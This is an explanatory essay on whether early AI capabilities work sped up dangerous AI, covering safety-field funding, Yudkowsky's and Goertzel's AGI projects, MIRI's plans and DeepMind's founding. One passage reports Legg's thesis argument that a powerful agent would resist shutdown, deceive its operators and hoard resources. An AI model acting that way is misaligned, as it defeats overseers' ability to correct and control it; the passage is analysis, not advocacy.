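# Was AI capabilities research harmful in the 2000s and 2010s, when almost no alignment research existed?

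## The question and what "harmful" means in it

People who debate the risks of advanced artificial intelligence disagree about whether AI capabilities research did harm in the 2000s and 2010s. Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems able to do more, whatever its motive. Thousands of people did such work in universities and companies over those two decades. Until about 2015, at most a few dozen people worked on keeping a future, far more powerful AI safe, and by 2020 there were still only between fifty and a few hundred. The disagreement is partly about what particular people and laboratories brought about, and partly about how useful extra time to work on safety would have been when hardly anyone was doing that work.

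Some people think the work was harmful from the start. They argue that powerful AI will be dangerous unless researchers first learn how to control it, that nobody knows how long that will take, and that every advance in capabilities leaves less time to do it. In their view, developing a method of control ten years early would do almost no harm, whereas building a superhuman system ten years before the method may leave no second chance. Some of them add that the people who warned about AI made matters worse, because their warnings helped bring about the laboratories DeepMind and OpenAI. In the comments on *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant complained that Elon Musk had responded to the safety problem by starting what was essentially a capabilities company. The same participant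 said they had never heard anyone on the forum suggest, even informally, that people should stop contributing to AI development. Another replied that the forum had been hostile to capabilities work for years.

The post argues the opposite. Its author had given up research on AI strategy because a paper could turn out meaningless if one assumption about what advanced AI would look like was wrong. On this view, somebody has to build the systems before anyone can study how to make them safe, and it is better to build them early, while progress is slow, than to delay and face a sudden spurt later. The author's example is Redwood Research, a safety organisation that runs experiments on language models. Had the deep learning revolution come later and gone faster, an organisation like it would have had less time for its experiments. On a more moderate version of this view, capabilities work does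 harm only once safety progress falls behind. One commenter thought the case for more capabilities had perhaps been stronger "earlier in the game" and had weakened once language models gave safety researchers plenty to do.

### Terms

Both sides care mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people can. Alignment research is the part of AI safety that works on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, recorded an early example of an alignment problem in his notes of an interview with the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The problem was how to build a program that repeatedly rewrites its own source code but keeps the same overall goal. Developing an algorithm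 that lets a neural network recognise more photographs correctly is capabilities research.

Much work is both capabilities and alignment research. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI released in 2022, would confidently make up answers to questions it had no information about. A company selling such a model wants to fix this because customers dislike it, and an alignment researcher wants to fix it because it resembles deception. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer, also counts as both. Capabilities projects differ in how much they teach about control. Builders who understand their design may learn something about how to control it, but they would learn very little from running a giant simulation of evolution until something intelligent emerged.

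The counterfactual effect of an act is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If a laboratory publishes a training method in March and a rival would have published it in September, the counterfactual effect is only that the method is available six months earlier. A development is overdetermined when other people or causes would have brought it about soon anyway.

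Acceleration is how much sooner dangerous or transformative AI arrives because of an act. The six months in the example may not all count as acceleration. If computers will be too slow to exploit the method for another five years, the acceleration may be zero, because everyone has to wait for the hardware anyway. If the method was the last missing piece, the acceleration is the full six months.

### Three readings of "harmful"

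An act can be harmful in its actual consequences, harmful in expectation given what people knew at the time, or blameworthy. Arguments about early AI research often switch between these meanings.

A paper's actual harm, its expected harm and its author's blame can differ. Suppose a doctoral student in 2009 publishes a trick that makes neural networks train twice as fast. Decades later, historians work out that the trick brought AGI forward by a year, and that one more year of alignment research would have averted a disaster. The paper's actual consequences were terrible. Its expected consequences may well have been good, since in 2009 the trick seemed very unlikely to shift the date of AGI and likely to improve medical imaging. It is also hard to blame a student who had never met the argument that AI might be catastrophic. Suppose instead that she accepted that argument, believed AGI was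 ten years off and published to advance her career, but another group posted the same trick a week later. She would be to blame even though her paper did practically no harm.

Warnings about advanced AI long predate the 2000s, so it is fair to ask what researchers knew. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it stayed docile. By 2011 the Singularity Institute was telling GiveWell that it hesitated over patents and commercial products because releasing knowledge generally useful for building AGI could be dangerous. GiveWell's Karnofsky agreed that unfriendly AI was an existential risk but thought this caution was mistaken. He suggested that the institute could gain money and credibility by publishing or selling innovations in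 "benign areas" such as speech recognition and language translation. Translation proved a poor example, because Google researchers devised the transformer, the architecture of later language models, for that task in 2017. Two informed parties who both took the danger seriously thus disagreed about whether to publish, which makes it hard to blame researchers who had heard far less. It is still an open question whether the expected harm was large.

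### The two factors

How much harm an act did depends on how much sooner it made dangerous AI arrive, and on what the lost time would have been worth. As a rough formula:

harm ≈ acceleration (in years) × value of a year at that point

One way to measure the value of an extra year before AGI is by how much it would have lowered the probability of catastrophe, minus any harm from the delay. If a laboratory brought AGI forward by three months, and a year would have cut the risk by two percentage points, the laboratory added half a percentage point of risk. A breakthrough that others would soon have made anyway does little harm, however valuable the time. A large acceleration also does little harm if nobody could have used the time to reduce the risk, and it helps if the delay would have done more harm than good. Expected harm can be calculated the same way, using estimates a reasonable person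 could have made at the time instead of the true values. Blame also depends on what the person believed and why they acted.

The value of a year is the harder factor to estimate, partly because it is unclear which year is lost. Suppose that work done in 2005 moves AGI from 2041 to 2040. If the alignment field grows over time through books, teaching and careers, regardless of AI progress, the world loses the final year, when thousands of people might have been working on the problem. If the field grows because capable systems alarm people and give them something to study, then earlier systems make it grow earlier too, and the lost year is one of the early ones, when almost nobody was working on the problem. The harm could be a hundred times greater in the first case.

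One commenter in the LessWrong discussion argued that, unless early capabilities work makes the arrival of AGI more gradual, speeding it up amounts to having every alignment researcher hibernate for some years and then go back to work, which cannot be better than letting them work throughout. The commenter doubted that early work makes the arrival more gradual, because sufficient hardware already existed and capabilities research was the only large obstacle left. But that was a judgement about the hardware of 2022. In 2000 or 2010, slow computers were a plausible second obstacle, so the objection is weaker against work done then. Another commenter framed the choice as one between ten more years, with the kind of system that will become AGI available to study only for the last two, and six years with it available throughout. Which is better depends on how much more researchers can do when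 they have such a system to study.

### People and money

No one has made a consistent count for the whole period. The table gives the closest figures, most of which cover all of AI safety, not just alignment.

| Year | People in AI safety | Money for AI safety | AI as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | a handful | no record | about $0.55bn of venture capital in US start-ups |
| 2010 | one or two dozen at most | about $0.5m at the Singularity Institute, plus a few others | $163m from one US government funding division |
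| 2015 | about 30 | $3.3m | $195m from the same division; about $3bn in start-up deals worldwide |
| 2020 | 50 to 230 (technical) | no count; forecast of $10.5m for 2017 | no comparable figure |
| 2025 | about 1,100 (600 technical) | $110m–130m from philanthropy (2024) | $286bn of US private investment |

In 2000, the safety side consisted of little more than the Singularity Institute, which three people founded that July. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a prospective donor's review of the institute's tax filings, has no data before 2002. From 2002 to 2004 the institute's grants went to one person, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and it ended 2004 with roughly $32,000 in hand. Computerworld's *Stanford AI Index finds rapid technical progress industry growth* (2017) reported that venture capital for AI start-ups had grown sixfold since 2000 to around $3.3 billion, which implies about $0.55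 billion in 2000. According to the World Economic Forum's *These charts will change how you see the rise of artificial intelligence* (2017), the number of AI papers approached 20,000 in 2016, nine times the level of two decades before. Both reports draw on the first AI Index, from a Stanford-led team, so they do not confirm each other.

The 2010 figures are based on Karnofsky's interview with the Singularity Institute, which put its spending at around $500,000 a year. The interview notes name eight people, several of whom worked on books about rationality, a conference or a plan to review the science of nutrition. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford adds a few more people, so "one or two dozen" is a generous guess for the total. For comparison, AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* (2017) gives a budget of $163 million for the division of the US National Science Foundation that covers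 AI. Only one of the division's three programmes is AI in the narrow sense, but even a third of that budget is about a hundred times what the Singularity Institute spent.

Funding for AI safety in 2015 is better documented than the number of people working on it. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) added up the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked on existential risk from superintelligence, and estimated the cost of each industry researcher at roughly $300,000. Spending came to $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. The method leaves out mainstream computer science that might prove relevant, such as software verification, and it overstates growth whenever a researcher moves from a charity to a company at a higher salary. The start-up total, by contrast, is too broad, because it includes firms that merely applied existing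 AI to advertising or health care.

Headcounts are less reliable. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates each listed organisation's full-time staff from team pages, LinkedIn and publications, for a total of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers. For earlier years, it assumes that each organisation always had its present size, which gave about 50 people for 2015. A commenter who was around at the time remembered 30 at most, and the post's author agreed that 50 was too high. Another commenter noticed that each revision of the data raised the historical numbers, and inferred that the current total might be 50 to 100 per cent too low.

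Estimates for 2020 are very uncertain. Vox put the number of full-time technical researchers at about 50, while projecting the post's growth rate of 21 per cent a year backwards from 2025 gives about 230. Funding estimates also depend on what counts as safety spending. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, almost three times the forecast for the entire safety field that year. Whether that grant counts as safety funding depends on one's view of OpenAI.

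The philanthropic total for 2024 comes from Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, and deserves little weight. It also omits what companies spend on their own safety teams. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a digest of tax filings, is more reliable and shows that MIRI alone spent $6.51 million in 2024, about as much as the whole field spent in 2016. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts US private investment in AI at $285.9 billion for 2025. Any single headcount could be wrong by a factor of two or more, but no plausible correction would close the gap between the two sides.

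### Differential technological development

When so few people are on one side and so many on the other, one natural response is to change the proportion instead of trying to stop the larger side. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea differential technological development in *Existential risks* (2002). It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. Bostrom argued that bans are weak because somebody will probably develop any technology that is feasible and promises large profits, and for some technologies a single breach could be fatal. But people can influence the rate of progress and, to some extent, the order in which technologies arrive. For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons, and defences against self-replicating nanomachines before the machines.

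When Bostrom applied this idea in 2002, he did not use it to argue against capabilities research. He counted superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies especially worth promoting. He thought its dangers were real, but that people would have to face them sooner or later. Meanwhile, a superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the period between the arrival of dangerous nanotechnology and the development of defences against it. "Getting superintelligence early is desirable", he wrote. In terms of the two factors, he took the value of a year's delay to be negative, because the other risks would continue while the world waited. Building such a machine was by then the official purpose of the Singularity Institute, whose tax forms until 2006 gave its mission as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

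## The AGI projects of the 2000s

When Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000, he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, for much the same reason Bostrom gave two years later. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He thought a machine more intelligent than any person could prevent that, but only if it arrived first. He therefore set a target date of 2010 and thought 2005 would be better.

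The machine would start as a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself repeatedly until it surpassed people. Yudkowsky modelled it on Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had produced new ideas in game-playing and chip design. He proposed a shared core to which programmers would add a module for each subject. A module for cash flow, for example, would represent a company's payments, detect simple facts about them, relate those facts to goals and eventually invent ways of meeting a goal. The first customers would be software firms. An AI that found bugs would save them money and be a step towards one that could rewrite its own code. None of this existed yet. Yudkowsky had half a megabyte of notes on Flare, the programming language he meant to use, but no final design, and he admitted that announcing it in that state was "aggravated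 vaporware".

Much of the plan would have sped up other people's AI work too. Yudkowsky wanted to keep demand for computer chips strong so that processors would go on getting faster, and to encourage programs that need enormous computing power so that companies would build the machines to run them. He also wanted rich supporters in Silicon Valley, and he wanted the project to be ready to move to Australia or China, or to go underground, if governments tried to restrict AI research.

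Once the institute existed, it dropped the idea of an open-source project with an industry around it and planned for a small private research team. According to the original plan, a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding, but Yudkowsky now believed that a seed AI might take fewer resources than he had thought.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Safety work began as an addition to this programme. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked whether a machine mind would benefit the world, and described the design features that a benevolent or "Friendly" one would need. At about the same time, in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky announced that the institute was starting to promote Friendly AI to other AI projects, and that its long-term purpose was still to "directly implement" the Singularity, meaning the creation of an intelligence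 greater than ours.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates the real break in his thinking to late 2002, when he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that, if built, they would have killed him and everyone else. Until then he had accepted in principle that an AI project could go wrong, but had not felt that his own could. He had assumed that if humanity survived long enough to build a superintelligence, it would be too intelligent to turn out badly.

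Yudkowsky drew two lessons. First, AI researchers often argued, as he had himself, that if they paused to work on safety, a more careless project would overtake them. He now thought this missed the point, because the best of the available projects may still not be good enough, and an unsafe machine kills everyone no matter who else was competing. Second, he concluded that someone who does not know how minds work cannot estimate how much harm that ignorance will do. He had constructed careful arguments for going ahead without complete knowledge, but the only policy that would have saved him in 1997 was to refuse to proceed until he knew that it was safe.

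Yudkowsky still intended to build an AGI, but only after working out how to make it Friendly. He complained that researchers in the field respected people who were writing code, or who said they would start as soon as someone paid them, while anyone who said "I'm not ready" lost a great deal of status.

### Webmind, Novamente and OpenCog

Other people were writing code, the best known of them Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher whose New York company Webmind was trying to build AGI while selling commercial applications. In October 2025 Goertzel published *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In it he recalled that Yudkowsky visited him in 2000 to persuade Webmind perhaps to stop, or at least to think much harder about safety and about making AGI good for everyone. On the same visit, Yudkowsky showed him plans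 for Flare, which Yudkowsky was designing so that he could create AGI himself. Goertzel sees this as a contradiction that has run through Yudkowsky's whole career.

Goertzel was writing a quarter of a century later, and documents from the time support only part of his story. By the time of the tax-exemption notice, the institute had a policy of promoting Friendly AI to other projects. But Yudkowsky's own texts from 2000 urge speed, and by his own account he did not tell even himself to stop until late 2002. He may have asked Webmind to pause when he was not prepared to do so himself, or Goertzel may have mistakenly attributed some of Yudkowsky's later views to the visit.

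Webmind tried to produce a mind from a large population of interacting software agents, and sold programs for sorting text and predicting markets. It closed in 2001, after the dot-com boom ended. Goertzel and several colleagues then started Novamente, whose software stored knowledge as a network of weighted links and applied several methods to it, including probabilistic logic and a search that evolves small programs. The company's most visible product was a set of virtual pets that learned tricks from their owners in online worlds. In 2008 it released part of its code as OpenCog, an open-source project that outside programmers could join.

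None of the three came anywhere near AGI. Goertzel had been optimistic: MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page lists his 2007 talk "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try", which would have meant 2016. The one direct descendant is Hyperon, a redesign of OpenCog that Goertzel's team was still building in 2025. He says that it differs greatly from large language models, which in his view lack the structure that human-level AI needs. So even by his account, the systems that companies now sell owe little to this line of work.

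### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel was the institute's head of research for a time in the 2000s and left on friendly terms, though he disagreed with it about fundamentals. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) accepted that AGI carried risks and might even threaten human existence. He rejected a stronger claim, which he called the Scary Idea, that anyone who built an advanced AGI without first proving it Friendly would very probably end the human race. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear argument for this claim, so he constructed one himself.

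The argument he put together starts with the claim that hardly any possible minds would care about people, so a mind picked at random would almost certainly be indifferent to us. Human values are also complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly the right values could still do terrible things. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it may improve itself so quickly that nobody can correct it. If all of this is true, an AGI without a proof of safety is probably fatal. Goertzel did not think it was all true. He later explained that nobody builds an AGI by picking a mind at random, and that its makers would give it some version of human values and the initial purpose of serving at least some people. He also thinks that intelligence and compassion tend to grow together, as they seem to in mammals compared with reptiles, and that people can best shape an AGI by interacting with it as it learns.

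Yudkowsky had answered an earlier form of this objection in 2008. He wrote that when he told would-be builders how small the target was, they replied that he could not know their design would fail. He compared this to someone asking how he could be so sure they would not win the lottery, since their uncertainty did nothing to improve their odds. A reader of Goertzel's 2025 essay replied more narrowly that Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that beneficial AGI is impossible with anything like current techniques, in which developers train a system without designing its insides.

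The lottery comparison is fair to a builder who has no idea how to influence a machine's values, but less fair to Goertzel, who claims that builders can influence them. No AGI existed in 2010, so neither he nor the institute could show who was right. Their disagreement determines how much a year of delay would have helped. If builders learn to shape an AGI by raising it, waiting achieves little, but if they need a theory first, every year spent on the theory helps.

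### MIRI's plan to build its own

After 2002, the institute still aimed to build AI itself. It thought that an international treaty restricting AI would be hard to enforce, and its main answer to the danger was to promote AI whose benevolent motives would survive self-improvement. After the institute became MIRI, a reply on its behalf in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* defined success as "actually constructing an FAI", a Friendly AI, and said it would be very dangerous to organise MIRI around any other aim. A participant in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) also argued for technical work because strategists could learn some of what they needed to know, such as how many worse-than-fatal designs lie close to a Friendly one, only by trying to build the systems.

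Wei Dai, a pioneer of digital currency, had criticised this plan while most people on LessWrong supported it. His post *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* responded to Carl Shulman, who had defended the plan because he expected a small team to hold itself to very high standards of proof and abandon any design it could not show to be safe. Dai replied that people have made progress on many significant philosophical problems but have fully solved practically none. A Friendly AI depends on philosophical ideas about values and decisions, so a small team might have to build one on ideas that nobody could confirm in time. One participant in the debates thought that working on Friendly AI was then likely to do more harm than good, because it would bring AGI sooner and leave less time for other ways of reducing the risk.

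In 2026 Dai returned to the subject in an exchange with Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher formerly at DeepMind. Ngo had praised the early rationalist community around LessWrong and MIRI for its intellectual clarity, and had criticised Karnofsky for taking eight years to accept its warnings and then giving most of his money to more prestigious organisations. Dai replied that MIRI's plan, for about as long, had been to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team that might include only one philosopher. He argued that more money for MIRI in 2016 would have funded that plan.

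Ngo asked for evidence that the plan was still alive in 2016. Dai replied that it had been stated around 2013 and not clearly retracted until much later. A researcher who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 had also told him that MIRI was trying to recruit people for a serious push towards AGI. Dai added that by 2016 MIRI was moving to a more limited aim, an AGI that would carry out one specific task to make the world safe. This is good evidence about 2013 but rather weak evidence about 2016, because the case for 2016 relies on the lack of a retraction and one person's account of events inside MIRI. Even in 2013, MIRI mostly did mathematics and tried to interest academic mathematicians in it.

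Ngo's main defence of the plan was that it would do little harm if it failed. Its first step was agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of idealised reasoning agents, and MIRI would not spend large amounts of money and computing power on systems it did not understand. If this research produced no theory, nobody would build anything. A successful theory would give MIRI a much better understanding of agency, and it could then reconsider the rest of the plan. Another participant agreed that MIRI's attempt had not made the world's situation much worse, but thought that grants to OpenAI had.

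The defence works if the plan failed completely, as the building part roughly did, but it is weaker if the plan partly succeeded. Several people in the same debate asked what insight into the nature of agents could help with alignment and be useless for capabilities. Other laboratories might have used a half-finished theory to build AGI sooner without solving the problem of control. Ngo has some intuitions about why theory helps alignment more than capabilities, but he conceded that this was a deep gap in his argument.

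### Whether the projects did harm

The technical work in these projects does not seem to have directly sped up AI development. Flare, Webmind, Novamente and OpenCog led to no system that made later AI more powerful, and MIRI never built an AGI. The actual harm from their code was practically zero.

An informed outsider could have predicted most of this. The institute had very little money and no working design, and the AI field had a long record of failed promises. One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay put the chance that his approach would ever produce an AGI at zero and wished for a market to bet on it. Suppose a more cautious outsider in 2000 gave such a project one chance in ten thousand of producing AGI in 2010 instead of 2040. The expected acceleration is thirty years divided by ten thousand, or about one day. With one chance in a hundred, it is nearly four months, which is a lot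 for a handful of programmers. The average also doesn't reflect how bad a success would have been, since an AGI in 2010 would have come before almost all the alignment research done so far.

The builders did not expect to fail, so their low odds of success are a poor excuse for anyone who believed both that the project would work and that AGI might be catastrophic. Yudkowsky rejected that excuse for himself. He thought it would be vain to say that he had almost destroyed the world, but equally wrong to say that he had never come close because he had no code. He had fully intended to go through with it. Goertzel's case is different because he had heard the warning in person and disagreed with it. If he was at fault, it was for misjudging the risk.

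The projects had more influence through their people and ambitions than through their code. Goertzel edited a book called *Artificial General Intelligence*, which included a chapter by Yudkowsky and, by Goertzel's account, popularised the term in 2005. From 2006 he organised an annual conference on AGI. In the same year the institute founded the Singularity Summit with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. According to MIRI, the event regularly drew more than 800 people. Its speakers included people trying to build AGI and people worried about those efforts. Goertzel presented OpenCog there in 2008. In 2010 Demis Hassabis spoke about a new approach to AGI, and Shane Legg sat on a panel with Goertzel and Yudkowsky. Hassabis and Legg founded DeepMind that year with Mustafa Suleyman, and Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel.

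Legg had worked at Webmind and suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel. Webmind gave him colleagues who shared his ambition to build AGI at a time when most academics found the idea embarrassing. It probably did not give him the ambition itself, since someone who takes a job at a company like that already has it. He also knew the case for caution. In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, he called the plan to solve Friendliness first "risky". He thought researchers would probably miss important things without a concrete design to work on. He also thought Friendliness would take longer to solve than the first powerful AGI would take to build, so a team that started with safety was unlikely to be first. Another commenter replied that getting somewhere faster was pointless unless the plan led to a good outcome.

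## The founding of DeepMind, 2010 to 2014

People who think early warnings about AI backfired often point to the London company DeepMind. A New York Times reporter made this case briefly in a 2025 profile of Yudkowsky (also published as DT Next's *DoomsdAI*), writing that Google owes him some of its success in AI because he introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel. Thiel became their first major investor, and Google bought the company in 2014.

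Two recent biographies cover the story at greater length: Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), about Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), about Hassabis. Hagey gives Yudkowsky a larger part than Mallaby does. In *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, an extract from her book, she argues that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders, shaped Thiel's early investments in AI and helped bring Thiel and DeepMind together. Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours, tells the story mainly as the result of Hassabis's ambition.

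Nobody disputes that Yudkowsky helped, but it is much less clear how much difference his help made, and the answer varies from one step in this history to the next.

### Yudkowsky, Legg and Hassabis

Legg is the founder Yudkowsky is most likely to have inspired, and the two were debating online by 2008. But Legg also got ideas about superintelligence from Marcus Hutter, who supervised his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), in Switzerland. Hutter had devised a mathematical definition of an ideal agent called AIXI. This agent considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, and gives a program *n* bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. It rules out programs whose predictions turn out wrong, then takes the action with the highest expected reward according to those that remain. No real computer could run AIXI, because there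 are infinitely many programs to check, but the definition gave Legg something precise that a real machine might approximate.

According to a summary of Mallaby's book at tianpan.co (2026), Legg wrote at the end of his thesis that such a machine would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, since it could not achieve its goal once off. It would also deceive operators who tried to constrain it and gather far more resources than its task required. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg called AI his "number one risk for this century". His estimates of the chance of catastrophe ranged from 5 to 50 per cent at different times.

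Legg would probably have wanted to build AGI even if he had never read Yudkowsky. He had already worked at Webmind, and Hutter's theory gave him a separate reason to think AGI would be dangerous. He also rejected Yudkowsky's advice to solve Friendliness first. So Yudkowsky may have had more influence on how worried DeepMind's founders were than on whether they founded it.

Hassabis owed Yudkowsky even less. He was a chess prodigy who designed computer games as a teenager and already wanted to build AI. During a later doctorate in neuroscience, he found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for memory, also struggle to imagine new experiences. He took this as a hint that an intelligent machine would need to simulate possible futures. He met Legg in 2009 at University College London. Mallaby writes in the biography that Hassabis was never part of "the Singularity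 crowd", in a passage reproduced in the LessWrong post *Book review*. Without Legg, Hassabis would probably still have tried to start an AI company, but he might not have looked for money at a conference about the Singularity.

### The introduction to Thiel

Hassabis had good reason to look for investors outside Britain. When he was raising money for his first company, a games studio, in the late 1990s, a London investor gave him far too much to drink at lunch and then offered him a job as a currency trader. By 2010 he had heard that California had real venture capitalists. *DeepMind and Google*, JPT's reprint of an article from the Economist's magazine *1843*, describes the talk he gave that August at the Singularity Summit, in a conference hall beside San Francisco Bay.

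Accounts differ on how Hassabis reached Thiel. According to the New York Times, Yudkowsky introduced them. According to *Book Review*, a review of Mallaby's biography on the Substack Millicosm, Legg brought Hassabis to the summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Mallaby himself didn't mention Yudkowsky when he told the story at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. He said that Hassabis met Thiel at the summit and, instead of describing his company, talked about chess, which Thiel had played seriously when he was young. Hassabis told him that the game was all about the balance between the bishop and the knight, and Thiel invited him to his house the next day to make his pitch. The summary at tianpan.co places the whole summit at Thiel's mansion, which is probably a mix-up between the house and the conference hall.

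These accounts are compatible. Yudkowsky may have made the introduction, and the remark about chess may have got Hassabis the longer meeting. But Hassabis would have had a good chance of reaching Thiel without Yudkowsky's help, since both founders were speaking at a conference that Thiel had helped to found, and Hassabis had spent months planning what to say to him.

The meeting is harder to imagine without the summit itself, which Yudkowsky's institute ran. Thiel was also an early funder of the institute, according to the introduction to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024). If Hagey is right that Yudkowsky affected how Thiel invested in AI, this influence mattered more than the personal introduction. Very few rich investors in 2010 would have listened to a stranger who wanted to build AGI, and Yudkowsky had spent years helping to create a setting where one would.

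### Who decided to invest

Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm, invested about $2 million. Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations that this bought half the company, which he called a derisively small price. He and the New York Times both presented the investment as Thiel's decision.

Elsewhere Mallaby has given much of the credit to Luke Nosek, a partner at Founders Fund who had co-founded PayPal with Thiel. According to Shortform's summary of a podcast interview with Mallaby (2026), Nosek championed the investment when most people thought AI was a dead end, and Thiel encouraged his partners to make such bets on their own. Another podcast summary, at Summify, contrasts Nosek's enthusiasm for DeepMind with Thiel's hands-off approach. But according to the account at tianpan.co, Thiel decided in a single meeting, and Nosek then joined the board. Perhaps Thiel agreed quickly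 and Nosek did most of the work after that.

Yudkowsky's influence was mainly on Thiel, so if Nosek was the one who believed in the company, Yudkowsky helped bring the founders to the firm but had less influence on its decision to invest.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who became a major donor to AI safety, played a smaller part in funding DeepMind than people sometimes assume. He is often listed with Thiel as one of its original backers, but a commenter on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, evidently Tallinn himself, called that description moderately misleading. The commenter said Tallinn's fund had skipped the first round, invested in the next two and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. So donors who were worried about AI helped DeepMind grow, but except for Thiel they do not seem to have helped start it.

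### If Thiel had said no

Mallaby thinks there was "no plan B", because nobody else was crazy enough to invest in an AI company whose first product was more than a decade away. If he is right, then without their first backer the founders would have had to stay in universities, join a large company or start with very little money. But founders who raise money at their first serious attempt never find out who else would have invested. Hassabis had already raised money for an ambitious games company in a country with hardly any venture capital, so he might well have found another backer within a year or two.

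Raising money for an AI company would have been much easier by the end of 2012. Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto had just shown that a neural network could recognise objects in photographs far better than any earlier method, and large technology companies had started to notice. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, Thiel lost interest in investing further by late 2012, partly because AI had become too mainstream for him. The reviewer reasonably finds this bizarre for 2012, but it suggests that DeepMind no longer needed an investor with Thiel's unusual tastes. A delay of more than two or three years therefore seems unlikely.

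Delaying DeepMind by two years would have delayed AGI by less than that. The people behind its early successes came from strong academic groups. Volodymyr Mnih, who led the work on Atari games, had studied reinforcement learning in Alberta and neural networks under Hinton. David Silver, who became central to the work on Go, had done his doctorate in Alberta under Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Without DeepMind they would probably have done related work in universities or at Google, though with fewer colleagues and perhaps less reason to combine their methods.

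One can make a very rough estimate of Yudkowsky's effect. Suppose that DeepMind would have started two years later without Thiel's money, and that each year's delay to DeepMind would have delayed AGI by one month. Suppose also that Yudkowsky's introduction and his years of influence on Thiel together raised the founders' chance of getting the money by 25 percentage points. The expected acceleration is then two months times a quarter, or about two weeks. All three numbers are guesses, and the one-month figure could easily be several times too low or too high. But the result would have to be more than twenty times too low for Yudkowsky's help to have brought AGI a year closer. The estimate leaves out how rivals reacted to DeepMind, which may matter more than anything DeepMind built.

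### The sale to Google

Thiel's money did not last long. By 2013 DeepMind had about fifty researchers and no product. According to tianpan.co, the founders wanted to raise $65 million in their third round, with Founders Fund as the main investor, but Nosek called to say that his partners no longer wanted to lead it. The round closed at just over $25 million, including $13.6 million from Horizons Ventures, which invests for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, and $9.2 million from Founders Fund. In Mallaby's telling, Thiel's partners wanted to know where the product was, and Hassabis found the question strange because he thought DeepMind was working on the biggest invention in human history.

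Google had several reasons to be interested in DeepMind. Its co-founder Larry Page was the son of an academic who had worked on early AI. Page may also have learned about DeepMind from Elon Musk, who had invested in the company and boasted about it to Page. In autumn 2013, at Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley, Page told Hassabis that Hassabis would need most of his career to build a company with enough computing power for AGI, and that Google already had that much.

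There were at least two other potential buyers. Facebook offered more money, but Hassabis went to dinner with Mark Zuckerberg and found him just as excited about 3D printing as about AI. Musk tried to put together a bid with Nosek, but Hassabis pointed out that Musk had no serious computing power. The extract in Readly's *The control key* (2023) recounts that Hassabis told Musk at their first meetings in 2012 to add AI to his list of threats to humanity, which was part of why Musk worried about it. Losing DeepMind to Google later became one of Musk's motives for helping to start OpenAI.

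Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $650 million. If it hadn't, Facebook probably would have. The founders might also have stayed independent. The LessWrong *Book review* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough money on their own, though it was hard. But they did so after DeepMind had shown investors what such a laboratory could do.

The sale to Google probably sped up DeepMind's research more than the original investment did. Mallaby says Google later spent nearly a billion dollars a year on the laboratory, about five hundred times what Founders Fund first put in. Yudkowsky had no known part in the sale. By then DeepMind's work was attracting buyers on its own, so it is hard to attribute everything Google funded there to an introduction in 2010.

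### What DeepMind had built by 2016

DeepMind first became well known for a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels and the score. The program combined deep learning, in which a neural network with many layers learns to recognise patterns in data, with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Researchers had tried to combine the two before, but training tended to become unstable.

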